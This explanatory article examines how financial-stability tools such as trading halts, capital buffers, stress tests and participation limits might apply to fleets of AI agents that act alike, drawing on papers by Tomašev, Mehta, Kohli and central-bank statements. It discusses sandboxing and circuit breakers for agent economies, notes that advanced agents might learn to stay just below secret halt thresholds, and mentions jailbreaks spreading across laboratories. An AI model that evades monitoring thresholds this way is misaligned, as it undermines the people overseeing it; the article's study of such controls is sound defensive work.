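# Trading halts, capital buffers and other financial stability tools for AI agents that act alike

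## What the tools do in finance, and what it means for AI agents to act alike

Banks, funds and traders sometimes get into trouble together because they hold the same assets or follow the same rules, and all try to sell at once when prices fall. Financial regulators have developed tools for this problem, including trading halts, capital buffers that grow in good times, stress tests and limits on the size of positions. Regulators call these tools macroprudential because they are designed to keep the whole financial system stable rather than to keep any one firm sound.

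A similar problem may be forming among AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to act over many steps, with little or no human review of each step. Companies run large numbers of them to write code, answer customers, move money and manage investments, and many are built on the same few models. A fault or bias in one model could show up in thousands of agents within the same hour. Central banks have begun to warn about this in financial markets, and some AI researchers want to know whether financial regulators' tools would also work on agents that don't trade.

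### One firm and the whole system

Traditional supervision, which economists call microprudential, checks banks one at a time. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009) explains why this can fail. When an asset becomes riskier, it is prudent for a single bank to sell it. But if many banks do the same, the price collapses and they all have to sell again.

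In an invented example, twenty banks each hold $100 million of the same bond, bought with $95 million of borrowed money and $5 million of the bank's own capital. Each wants to keep capital at 5 percent of assets. The bond then loses 1 percent of its value, leaving each bank with $99 million of assets and $4 million of capital, or about 4 percent. To get back to 5 percent, each bank sells $19 million of bonds and repays debt. A sale by one bank could go unnoticed, but the twenty banks together are selling $380 million. If that pushes the price down another 2 percent, each bank loses $1.6 million on the bonds it kept. Its capital falls to $2.4 million, and it has to sell about $30 million more to get back to 5 percent. The initial 1 percent fall has led to every bank losing over half its capital, although none did anything its own supervisor would have objected to.

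*Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) explains the difference between macroprudential and microprudential supervision by comparing the financial system to a portfolio of securities. At the time, Crockett ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. A macroprudential supervisor cares about the performance of the whole portfolio, and therefore about failures that happen together. A microprudential supervisor gives each security separate and equal attention. On the macroprudential view, the occasional failure of a single bank is tolerable, and trying to prevent every failure gives banks too much protection. The BIS's *Macroprudential frameworks* (2014) likens single-firm rules to a speed limit that stays the same for trucks and cars, in heavy traffic and on an empty road.

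### The four tools

A circuit breaker pauses trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. In the United States the main one depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a fall of 7 percent stops trading across the market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent does so again, unless it is already 3:25 in the afternoon. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Individual stocks have their own version: if a price reaches the edge of a band around its average for the past five minutes, and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The failure that regulators have in mind is a rush of selling that exhausts the supply of willing buyers. (Programmers also use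 "circuit breaker" for code that stops calls to a failing service, and AI researchers use it for a method of training models against harmful output, but here it has its financial sense.)

The countercyclical buffer concerns bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before its lenders lose anything. It is meant to address lending booms that leave all banks weak at the same time. When authorities judge that total lending is growing too fast, they require banks to hold extra capital, as BIS's *The capital buffers in Basel III* sets out. When losses arrive, authorities can release the buffer so that banks can take the losses without cutting off credit. At a buffer rate of 1 percent, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets holds an extra $1 billion. Unlike a trading halt, the buffer has no automatic numerical trigger. Crockett argued a decade before the buffer existed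 that banks should build their defences while times still look good, because indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when the real risk is greatest.

In a stress test, a supervisor writes a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and works out how much capital each bank would have left at the end. A bank that falls below the required minimum may have to raise capital or cut its dividend. The test is meant to reveal weaknesses that ordinary conditions hide. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, emphasize the reverse stress test, which starts from a bank's failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. This helps when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they believe is usually the case with AI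 agents.

A position limit caps how much of something one participant may hold, such as the number of wheat futures contracts in one trader's account. A trader at the limit cannot add to the position, and a trader above it has to cut back. The aim is to keep any participant from becoming so large that its forced exit would move the price for everyone else. Banks face a similar rule, the large-exposure limit, which restricts how much a bank can have at stake with one borrower. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists limits on large exposures and on concentration among existing macroprudential tools. It was written for an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole.

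### Agents, fleets and foundation models

The user of an AI agent sets a goal, and the agent chooses how to reach it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that an agent can call on other AI systems and can act directly, for example by making a payment. This ability to act directly distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, whose advice a person may or may not follow.

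A typical agent runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many different products and agents share. One company trains the model, others adapt it for particular jobs, and a bank or hospital uses the result. Reed and colleagues point out that nobody along this chain has a complete picture of the system. Two firms could therefore buy agents from competing vendors without either knowing that both agents run on the same model.

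A fleet is a large number of agents that run at once and share a model, data or rules. Nagaraj and Lee give the examples of hundreds of coding assistants on one foundation model and a set of medical triage assistants on another. In those cases a single institution may own the whole fleet and can at least count its agents. But a fleet can also be spread across many operators who are unknown to one another, as sellers in a falling market usually are, and then no operator can see the whole fleet.

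### Why agents act alike

Agents show correlated behaviour when they take similar actions at the same time more often than they would if they decided independently. This can be desirable, as when a thousand agents all refuse the same fraudulent invoice. It is harmful when the shared action is a mistake, or when the action is sensible for one agent but does damage when many agents take it, like the bond sales above.

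A shared model is the most obvious cause. Nagaraj and Lee treat it as a common exposure, meaning that many agents depend on the same thing, so one bad update or successful attack reaches all of them. Their mathematics shows why a larger fleet gives no protection. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance in any year of a fault that costs $100. The expected cost is $1 per agent. If faults strike agents independently, the average cost across a very large fleet stays close to $1 per agent even in a bad year. If one fault strikes every agent together, the average over the worst 5 percent of years is $20 per agent, regardless of fleet size.

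Shared data can have the same effect. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a corrupt update to a data source used by many institutions could make them fail simultaneously. Sound data can also make agents act alike. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose at random whether to participate. With two of the models, about nine groups in ten were unanimous when all four agents saw the same identifier, but the agents' choices were nearly independent when each had a private one. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the input.

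Shared automatic rules can also make agents act alike. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models AI agents that manage savings for many clients and use a risk overlay, an automatic rule that cuts a portfolio's risk when volatility or losses pass a set level. One rule in the model reduces a client's risky holdings when prices become more volatile, and another halves them once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15 percent from its peak. Two agents with opposite opinions about the market may still sell on the same day, because the rule doesn't depend on their opinions. Investors used similar rules before AI agents existed. In October 1987, they had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold as prices fell, and the selling came during one of the worst crashes on record.

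Finally, agents react to one another when they read each other's output, call each other as tools and negotiate for their users. Suppose each agent adds half of its peers' average reaction to its own. News that would have moved each agent by one unit now moves it by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which comes to 2. This feedback only amplifies an existing push. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that if agents lean on their peers more heavily under stress, the fleet moves together even when every agent runs a different model and no outside shock is common to them. Using different models, the standard remedy for a shared model, does not address this cause.

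A single fleet can have all four, but they are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged. For example, a firm that switches its agents to a new model but keeps the old selling rule has changed much less than it may think.

### How many independent decisions are there?

Survey statisticians met a version of this problem long ago. Ten interviews in one household are worth less than ten interviews in ten households, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. The usual correction, which Kohli traces to the statistician Leslie Kish, carries over to agents directly. It gives the effective number of independent decision-makers, meaning how many fully independent agents would produce the same variation in the total, relative to its size, as the correlated fleet does:

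effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

N is the number of agents, and r is the average correlation between any two agents' decisions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each decision has variance s², the average of N decisions has variance (s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this result to AI agents voting on an answer. The average of n independent decisions has variance s²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number.

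For 1,000 agents with r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the effective number is about 3.3. Adding more agents barely raises it, because it approaches a limit of 1/r as N grows.

| Average correlation r | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
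| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The correlation in the 0.01 row would be hard to notice between any two agents, yet it reduces a thousand of them to the equivalent of 91 independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) concludes that when AI systems check each other's work at a correlation of 0.5, any number of agents on the same model is worth at most two opinions. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), varying the prompts does not remove the ceiling as long as the agents share an error.

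Because r is an average, it can hide a tight cluster of near-identical agents inside a varied fleet. A value measured in quiet months may also be too low for a crisis. Agents that respond sensibly to the same news will look correlated, so *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) first removes the part of each model's trading that observable market conditions explain, and correlates only the remainder. The effective number measures how varied the agents' decisions are, but not whether those decisions do any damage.

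### Three answers

Researchers who accept that agents may act alike disagree about what to do. Some would adapt the financial tools. Cecchetti and colleagues think the existing tools would largely suffice for AI in finance after some adjustment. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes extending safeguards such as circuit breakers to networks of agents more generally. Nagaraj and Lee hold that irreversible harm, which no later payment or repair can undo, has to be prevented beforehand, by putting dangerous actions out of the agents' reach or reducing their dependence on any one model. Kohli would change the agents' automatic rules so that the agents no longer all sell on the same signal at the same time.

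## The case for adapting the tools

A company that tests its own agents carefully may still not know that its competitors' agents share a weakness with them or are about to make the same trade. If officials wait until trouble is visible to discuss a response, fast agents may finish acting before the officials agree on one. Supporters of adapting the financial tools therefore want someone to watch all the agents together, and they want the response agreed in advance.

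The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, shares the concern. Its November assessment warned that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each system does what its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example from outside the markets, in which a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, might work on one laboratory's agents and then on similar agents elsewhere before any laboratory has finished its internal review. Both problems could arise even if every firm had passed its own safety checks.

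### Circuit breakers for an economy of agents

Tomašev and colleagues have the broadest plan for halting agents. They expect agents to buy and sell services among themselves and think a large group of agents with different skills could together become as capable as an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task people routinely do. Nobody would have built or tested that collective as a single system, so Tomašev and colleagues would have the agents trade inside a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure.

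A sealed sandbox would be safe but of little use, because the agents' work is valuable only if it affects the outside world. The plan therefore allows a limited number of monitored openings. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they took effect. Tomašev and colleagues admit that harm could also get out through each opening, and that agents could produce more work than people can check. These risks are a reason to have automatic brakes as well.

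An economy of agents may have no equivalent of the S&P 500 to signal trouble, so the proposed circuit breaker would monitor several indicators, including a sudden rise in how often agents transact with one another, one group of agents taking an unusual share of the available resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. Transaction frequency is the closest to a falling share price, since it would reveal a rush to transact. The rate of tool creation relates more to sudden growth in what agents can do, which might happen even if they don't act alike.

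The breaker would respond in steps. Suppose that the purchasing agents of a thousand companies all read the same false report of a chip shortage and start bidding against one another. The breaker could begin by charging more for each transaction or limiting how many requests an agent may send per minute. It could apply these measures only to the fastest agents or only to the market for chips. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential activity across the system. In a real emergency, the operators could also switch off particularly dangerous functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

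Restarting would have stricter conditions than in the stock market, where trading resumes after a set time whether or not anyone has found the cause. In the sandbox, full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This helps prevent the same rush from starting again, but a fault that is hard to diagnose could keep thousands of harmless agents idle. Tomašev and colleagues also want procedures for resuming work safely if the halt turns out to have been a mistake. Because an agent may have handed parts of its job to others, the operators would need a record of those subtasks to stop them too.

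American investors can look up the thresholds that trigger a trading halt, but Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the thresholds for AI agents secret and change them over time. They expect that advanced agents would otherwise learn to stay just below the limit, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. Secrecy might also discourage agents from rushing to act before a halt they can see coming. However, a company could not know in advance what would stop its own agents.

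In support of the whole approach, Tomašev and colleagues argue that regulating what passes between agents may be easier than understanding what goes on inside a single very capable model. Transactions leave records, and an operator can slow them down without knowing why an agent made them. This argument is good if the agents transact inside the sandbox, but much weaker if they transact on the open internet. The paper gives no numerical thresholds and no test of the breaker. Tomašev and colleagues describe a future network rather than today's agents, and they acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed.

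### Bank capital rules for AI laboratories

Mehta starts from Basel III, the international rules for banks that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and applies them to the AI systems that laboratories use internally for research, testing and production. These are often the most capable versions, used before public release, and few laws cover them. Mehta would extend the scheme to released products later. A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and similar problems, and pass them to expert groups that already have response plans. Mehta also proposes an AI counterpart for each of six banking mechanisms.

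| Mechanism in banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital: more capital against riskier assets | Safety buffers: more testing, audits and restrictions for riskier deployments |
| Stricter rules for the most important global banks | Stricter rules for "systemically important AI institutions" |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods |
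| Public disclosure of risks and capital | Publication of computing use, safety-test results and numbers of incidents |
| Living wills: plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency |
| Technical expertise inside central banks | A government unit whose own machine-learning experts can check laboratories' claims |

Some of these tools already exist in part. The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and government AI institutes employ technical experts. But Mehta finds no existing counterpart to the countercyclical controls, and nothing that fully matches the safety buffers. There has also been some retreat on emergency plans. The AI company Anthropic's safety policy once included commitments to pause, but a 2026 rewrite replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports.

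Three scores would determine how strict the controls on a model are. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is a rough estimate of how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective amount of computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the sector so far. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model. ECAR is analogous to a bank's risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan for more than a safe one. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a powerful model in a sealed environment would score almost nothing. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum R for highly capable models, since a laboratory can connect such a model to other systems very quickly.

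Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) covers how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum over all evaluators of (hours × independence × access)

Independence has a maximum of 1, for testers with no ties to the laboratory, so a thousand hours of testing by the laboratory's own staff counts for much less than a thousand by outsiders with the same access. Access is 1 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can train it further, and 0.2 for those who can only send it ordinary requests.

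The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) also runs from 0 to 1, but Mehta gives no formula for it. It would be based on a standard set of tests that measure how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and avoids misusing its tools, including under hostile prompts and on long tasks.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. About 400 researchers use it inside a laboratory, and it can write to a pipeline that feeds other software. Central estimates of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach give it an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only some of what the model's tools can do, so Mehta uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This roughly doubles the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. The central estimates would have kept the model below that threshold, so the laboratory has a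 reason to disclose more next time.

The testing score tells a similar story:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model falls well short of the 1,000 weighted hours that the strictest tier requires, and its robustness score of 0.62 is below the required 0.75. The laboratory would have to disconnect the model from the software pipeline until an independent audit, stop adding users and tools, and arrange further outside testing. The thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta would set the real ones through a pilot. The "buffer" consists of safeguards rather than money, so it is unclear whether it could absorb a loss as bank capital does.

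### Watching the whole sector

These checks cover one model at a time. To make the scheme macroprudential, Mehta adds up ECAR across the leading laboratories and tracks the total's growth rate. That rate is the main part of a proposed Capability Surge Index, which would also include dangerous-capability test results and the pace of improvement on standard tasks for agents. When the index rises quickly, the coordinator would consider tightening controls on everyone.

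In banking, the corresponding signal is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between the ratio of lending to GDP and its long-run trend. Neither number triggers a change automatically, but officials must explain in public why they are or are not raising the buffer. Mehta would measure the index over weeks or a few quarters, because AI advances much faster than a lending boom develops, and would have controls tighten at once after a particularly worrying test result. Mehta also expects controls that relax in calm periods to be more likely to survive a change of government than controls that only tighten.

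ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems at the time, which creates a difficulty for the index. If every laboratory doubled the autonomy of its models and changed nothing else, the most autonomous model would still score 1, the other models' scores would stay the same, and total ECAR would not change. Mehta regards it as an advantage that the scale moves with the sector, but the index would then have to rely on the test results to detect a general rise in autonomy. Total ECAR also does not show whether the models would fail together, because ten copies of one model and ten unrelated models of the same size could produce the same figure.

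Mehta addresses that question with a separate set of signals. The coordinator would track what laboratories have in common, such as base models, training data, cloud providers, outside tools and staff who move between them. For example, an alert would follow if the same type of jailbreak worked at two laboratories within one reporting period. This tracking comes closest to detecting a common exposure, and no laboratory could do it alone. Mehta concedes that the necessary measurements do not yet exist, and that bank regulators needed decades of compulsory reporting before they could measure the links between banks.

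A laboratory would be labelled a systemically important AI institution if its failure or compromise could do serious damage across the AI sector, because of what its models can do, how much computing power it controls or how many other systems depend on it. The label would apply to the whole laboratory and bring stricter requirements for all its work. Small and open-source projects would face very little paperwork. Similarly, the largest and most connected banks have to hold extra capital.

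Laboratories would have good reason to improve their scores without reducing the risk, and Mehta considers this the most important way the scheme could fail. Banks have done the same by choosing favourable assumptions when they calculate their own risk-weighted assets. To limit this, the latest Basel rules prevent a bank's own calculation from bringing the total below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. Mehta proposes a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of the laboratory's own figure next to the standard one, and audits with penalties. These measures would help with ECAR, but a standard table is only as reliable as its scale for autonomy, and nobody has tested one.

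Mehta also accepts that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. A bank's accounts have to balance, so an auditor can check them, but there is no equivalent check for an AI system's capability. Lenders and investors constantly reassess a bank's risk and charge it more if they are worried, while no market does this for an AI laboratory. Supervisors of AI have less time for judgment because the technology can change greatly within a few months. If capital buffers fail, a central bank can lend to the surviving firms, but nothing comparable could undo the spread of a dangerous AI system.

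Mehta thinks the lack of a rescuer makes precautions more important. It could equally be a reason to put the most dangerous actions out of agents' reach, as Nagaraj and Lee would. Mehta also takes seriously the harsher objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta replies that the scores are first attempts at measurement, to be corrected or abandoned after exercises in which one team simulates an incident and another responds. This is a reasonable way to develop the scheme, but the paper reports no such exercises, so it has not yet answered the objection.

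### What central banks have proposed

Central banks have concentrated on agents that trade or make payments. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The following month, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank was planning tests with other central banks to see whether trading agents would herd (all buy or sell together).

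Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the fullest account on 30 June 2026, in a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she moves the question from whether firms can use their models well to whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what the models do together. She mentions market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches (controls that shut a system down) only as something to investigate. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the BIS's innovation arm to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Breeden suggests this work could also explore "whether guardrails are needed" to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The alternatives it could examine are making markets more resilient and writing public policy goals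 into the agents' objectives.

Breeden makes definite recommendations only about cyberattacks. Breeden says authorities should treat the simultaneous disabling of many firms as more likely, improve their stress tests for that event, and strengthen arrangements for coordinating afterwards. Breeden also asks whether important firms need completely separate backup systems, or a way for one bank to take over another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks arranged in 2022. These measures are based on the same reasoning about joint failure, but they don't restrict the agents.

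Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that the Bank now saw a need for AI-specific rules, after years of insisting that existing ones were enough. Breeden was more cautious in the speech itself. She said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements *may* be needed. Three months later, on 30 September, Popowicz (2026) reported a stronger statement from the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, who called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation.

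Regulators still have some time to run the simulations before settling on a rule. Business Quarter describes a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 46 percent of responding financial firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee thinks agents have so far seen limited use in the most important financial functions, and it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

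Cecchetti and colleagues are readier to recommend changes. They propose that circuit breakers cover more of the financial system and operate more often, probably run by AI tools, so that a shock reaches fewer firms. They also say that designers should weigh a breaker's costs to society, watch for instability as prices approach the threshold, and avoid rules that merely send trading to another country. Whether halts calm a rush is disputed even for human traders.

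They would also adjust existing requirements. Banks might need more capital for operational risk if AI makes cyberattacks more frequent, and more cash or easily sold assets if depositors can leave faster. A supervisor could demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI imprudently. Central banks might have to lend to a wider range of institutions, and so quickly that they would need AI to help manage the lending. The financial version of the argument has an advantage over Mehta's here, because central banks can lend when the buffers run out.

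Another proposal would give AI companies "skin in the game" by making them bear a share of the losses if their systems cause harm. Similarly, investors often expect hedge fund managers to put much of their own wealth into their funds. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version for individual agents, which would deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks and forfeit it for malicious or negligent conduct. Either arrangement could encourage more care over each system. But a company may still sell a model that is reliable on its own to a thousand firms that then make the same trade, and it would pay for the resulting crash only if the law held it responsible. Cecchetti and colleagues agree that clear legal responsibility has to come first.

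Cecchetti and colleagues would also require financial products to carry labels explaining when and how they use AI. The labels are mainly for customers, but they could help a regulator find common exposures if they named the underlying model. Cecchetti and colleagues believe that supervisors would miss new risks if they relied on conventional tools, so they would need more staff, better computing and AI systems of their own.

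Their confidence in the existing tools is based on how AI had developed by autumn 2025, and they allow that later advances could require an entirely new approach to regulation. They also make a large exception for dependence on a few AI providers and the widespread use of similar models, which they accept may call for fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks.

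## The case for changing the agents' rules

Kohli tested ways to reduce market-wide selling in a simulated stock market. Varying the automatic rules by which agents cut risk, and slowing the sales that follow, worked much better than spreading the agents over more AI providers. Using more providers is the obvious remedy for dependence on a few, but it did not reduce the selling.

### A simulated market of AI-managed savings

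The simulated agents manage ordinary people's investments. Each agent forms a view of which shares will do well, chooses a portfolio, runs a risk check and then trades. It revises its target portfolio only when the client talks to it. The chance of that is 10 percent after a day when the market hasn't moved, and it rises with the size of the market's move. The risk check runs every day for every client.

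The risk overlays are part of the risk check. Half of the agents have a volatility target. For a client with 60 percent of their money in shares, the target is 12 percent a year, so if the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 24 percent, the agent halves the risky holdings. These agents all estimate volatility the same way, so they detect the same rise at the same time. Three in ten agents have the drawdown rule, which halves risky holdings after a 15 percent loss. In the basic version, the agents complete their sales the same day.

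An agent's view has a part that all AI models share, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client. Kohli took the size of the first part from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, which compared seven language models on 64 trading scenarios. Averaging over any number of those models would still leave about half the variance of a single one. For a very large number of agents, the effective number of independent decision-makers is then:

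effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the fraction of the variance in views that is specific to each client, which Kohli sets at 0.4, and c is the fraction of the remainder that all models share, which is 0.48. H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. One provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66 and the effective number about 2.0. Even if no two agents used the same provider, the effective number would be only 3.5.

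The underlying share prices come from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Kohli joined random stretches of real trading days, 20 days long on average, so that turbulent days still cluster and shares still fall together in a crisis. The agents' trades push prices away from this path. The push grows with the square root of the trades the market has not yet absorbed, so four times as much selling moves a price only twice as far. The market absorbs 5 percent of this backlog each day.

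Kohli measures the damage by how much the agents move the index. The tail loss is the five-day fall caused by the agents that is exceeded only 1 percent of the time. It was 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when agents held 1 percent of the market, 141 at 5 percent and 216 at 15 percent. Kohli also simulated an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views and overlays but made only monthly reviews, on different days for different clients. The AI agents' tail loss was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the older adviser's.

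### How selling feeds on itself

As with the banks' bonds, a sale lowers the price, and the lower price can trigger more sales. The loop gain is the ratio of each fall to the one before it, and it determines the total:

total fall = first fall / (1 − loop gain)

With a gain of 0.5, the total fall is twice as large as the first fall, and with a gain of 0.8 it is five times as large. At a gain of 1 or above, the falls never die out.

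The gain depends on how much of the market the agents hold, how much of those holdings follows a selling rule, how strongly the rule reacts and how far the sales move prices. Suppose the agents hold 10 percent of the market and half of those holdings follow the rule. After a 1 percent fall, the agents sell 1 percent of the holdings under the rule, or 0.05 percent of the market. If selling 0.1 percent of the market lowers prices by 1 percent, these sales lower them by another 0.5 percent, so the gain is 0.5. If the agents held 20 percent of the market, the gain would be 1.

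This formula assumes that prices fall in proportion to sales. With the square-root relationship, each additional sale lowers the price by less than the last, and Kohli found no tipping point at any agent share up to 15 percent. Kohli also ran a harsher version, in which prices fell in proportion to sales and every agent had an overlay. At an agent share of 20 percent, the tail loss reached 1,052 basis points, but the estimated gain was only 0.06, enough to enlarge an initial fall by about 6 percent. The estimate covers only the agents' reaction to the previous day's return, so it may miss slower reactions. Even so, it suggests that most of the damage in the simulation comes from many agents selling at once, and little from the spiral.

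### Similar views and synchronised actions

Kohli compared markets ranging from fully independent views to a single AI provider for everyone, and the tail loss in sell-offs did not rise with concentration. Among agents that acted strongly on their views, it was lower with one provider (144 basis points) than with independent views (205).

Kohli's explanation is that the agents' views are mostly about which shares to hold. An agent that rates a company highly buys its shares and sells others. If a million agents agree, they crowd into the same shares and distort their prices, but little money leaves the market. A risk overlay, by contrast, cuts all of a client's risky holdings together, so when many overlays act at once, they cause selling across the whole market.

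The lower loss with one provider seems to come from the square-root relationship, under which the first sales of a share lower its price the most. If the agents' shared views have already pushed some shares up and others down, a wave of selling moves all of them less than it would move shares that had not been heavily traded. When Kohli made prices respond in proportion to the amount traded, this advantage largely disappeared, but concentration still did not make the tail loss detectably worse.

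Kohli also generated 240 markets with random settings and tried to predict each one's later tail loss from its first two and a half years. Provider concentration had no predictive value, so a regulator who watched only the providers' market shares would have missed the danger. An index that combined the variability of the agents' total trading with market volatility and the price impact of trades accounted for 56 percent of the variation in tail loss among markets held back for testing.

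### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested each remedy on the same clients, views and underlying prices as the basic version, with agents holding 5 percent of the market. Client welfare here means average investment returns after trading costs, with a deduction for risk.

| Change | Effect on tail loss | Effect on client welfare (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% | +3 |
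| Much more personal views | +6% | +41 |
| Strong random noise in views | +12% | −226 |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% | +40 |
| Sales spread over ten days | −36% | +54 |
| Varied overlay settings | −52% | −2 |
| Participation limit, middle setting | −35% | 0 |
| Five-day sales, varied settings and participation limit | −63% | +36 |

Varied overlay settings accounted for most of the reduction. Clients kept a volatility target or a drawdown rule, but the targets, the thresholds and the period over which agents estimated volatility differed between clients. Adding ten equal providers and somewhat more personal views to the three successful measures left the reduction almost unchanged, at 62 percent.

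The best remedy depends on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying their settings cut the tail loss by 65 percent, while spreading sales over five days cut it by only 19 percent. A rise in volatility reaches all the agents at once, however slowly they trade, so it helps if they react to it differently. When every agent had the drawdown rule, spreading sales over five days cut the loss by 34 percent, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients hold different proportions of shares, so they already reach a 15 percent loss at different times, and the main problem is that each then sells so much at once.

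The participation limit caps the agents' combined trading. At the middle setting, once that trading passes 20 percent of normal daily volume, the agents may trade only 10 percent that day. Used alone, this setting restricted trading on 14.6 percent of days. A stricter version cut the tail loss by 59 percent but took effect on more than half of days. With the other two measures in place, the middle setting was needed on only 0.7 percent of days. The limit resembles a circuit breaker, except that other investors can still trade, so Kohli's package partly adapts the financial tools. The limit also requires a running total of agents' trades across firms, which Kohli proposes to compute without revealing any client's trades.

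The benefit to clients is less certain than the fall in tail losses. Kohli repeated the test under 14 other sets of assumptions, and the three measures together always cut the tail loss by between 59 and 70 percent. The effect on welfare ranged from −103 to +273 basis points a year, and none of those estimates was distinguishable from zero. The welfare figure is also a wealth-weighted average, so it does not show how clients fared if their agents had to sell later than others in a crash.

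Kohli then replayed the actual share prices of seven crises with agents added. In 2020 the 20 shares fell by 39.7 percent. Agents holding 10 percent of the market deepened that fall by 8.58 percentage points, to roughly 48 percent. With the three measures, the extra fall was 2.52 points, but the margin of error was plus or minus 2.63, so the true figure could be anywhere from nothing to over 5 points. The risk is greatest in sudden crashes. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents made the lowest point slightly less severe, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before the market reached bottom.

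### When one provider fails

Kohli also gave some agents a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days, as a poisoned data source might. When this affected only the agents of the dominant provider, which served about 80 percent of clients, the market fell by as much as 105 basis points. When it affected only the agents of one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 19 basis points. Model diversity is therefore worth having to protect against the failure of a single provider, even though it did not reduce ordinary sell-offs.

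Dividing the market equally among ten providers gave no protection when every provider received the false news. The fall was 128 basis points, compared with 122 at today's market shares. Varied overlays, slower sales and the participation limit reduced the fall at today's shares to 64 basis points.

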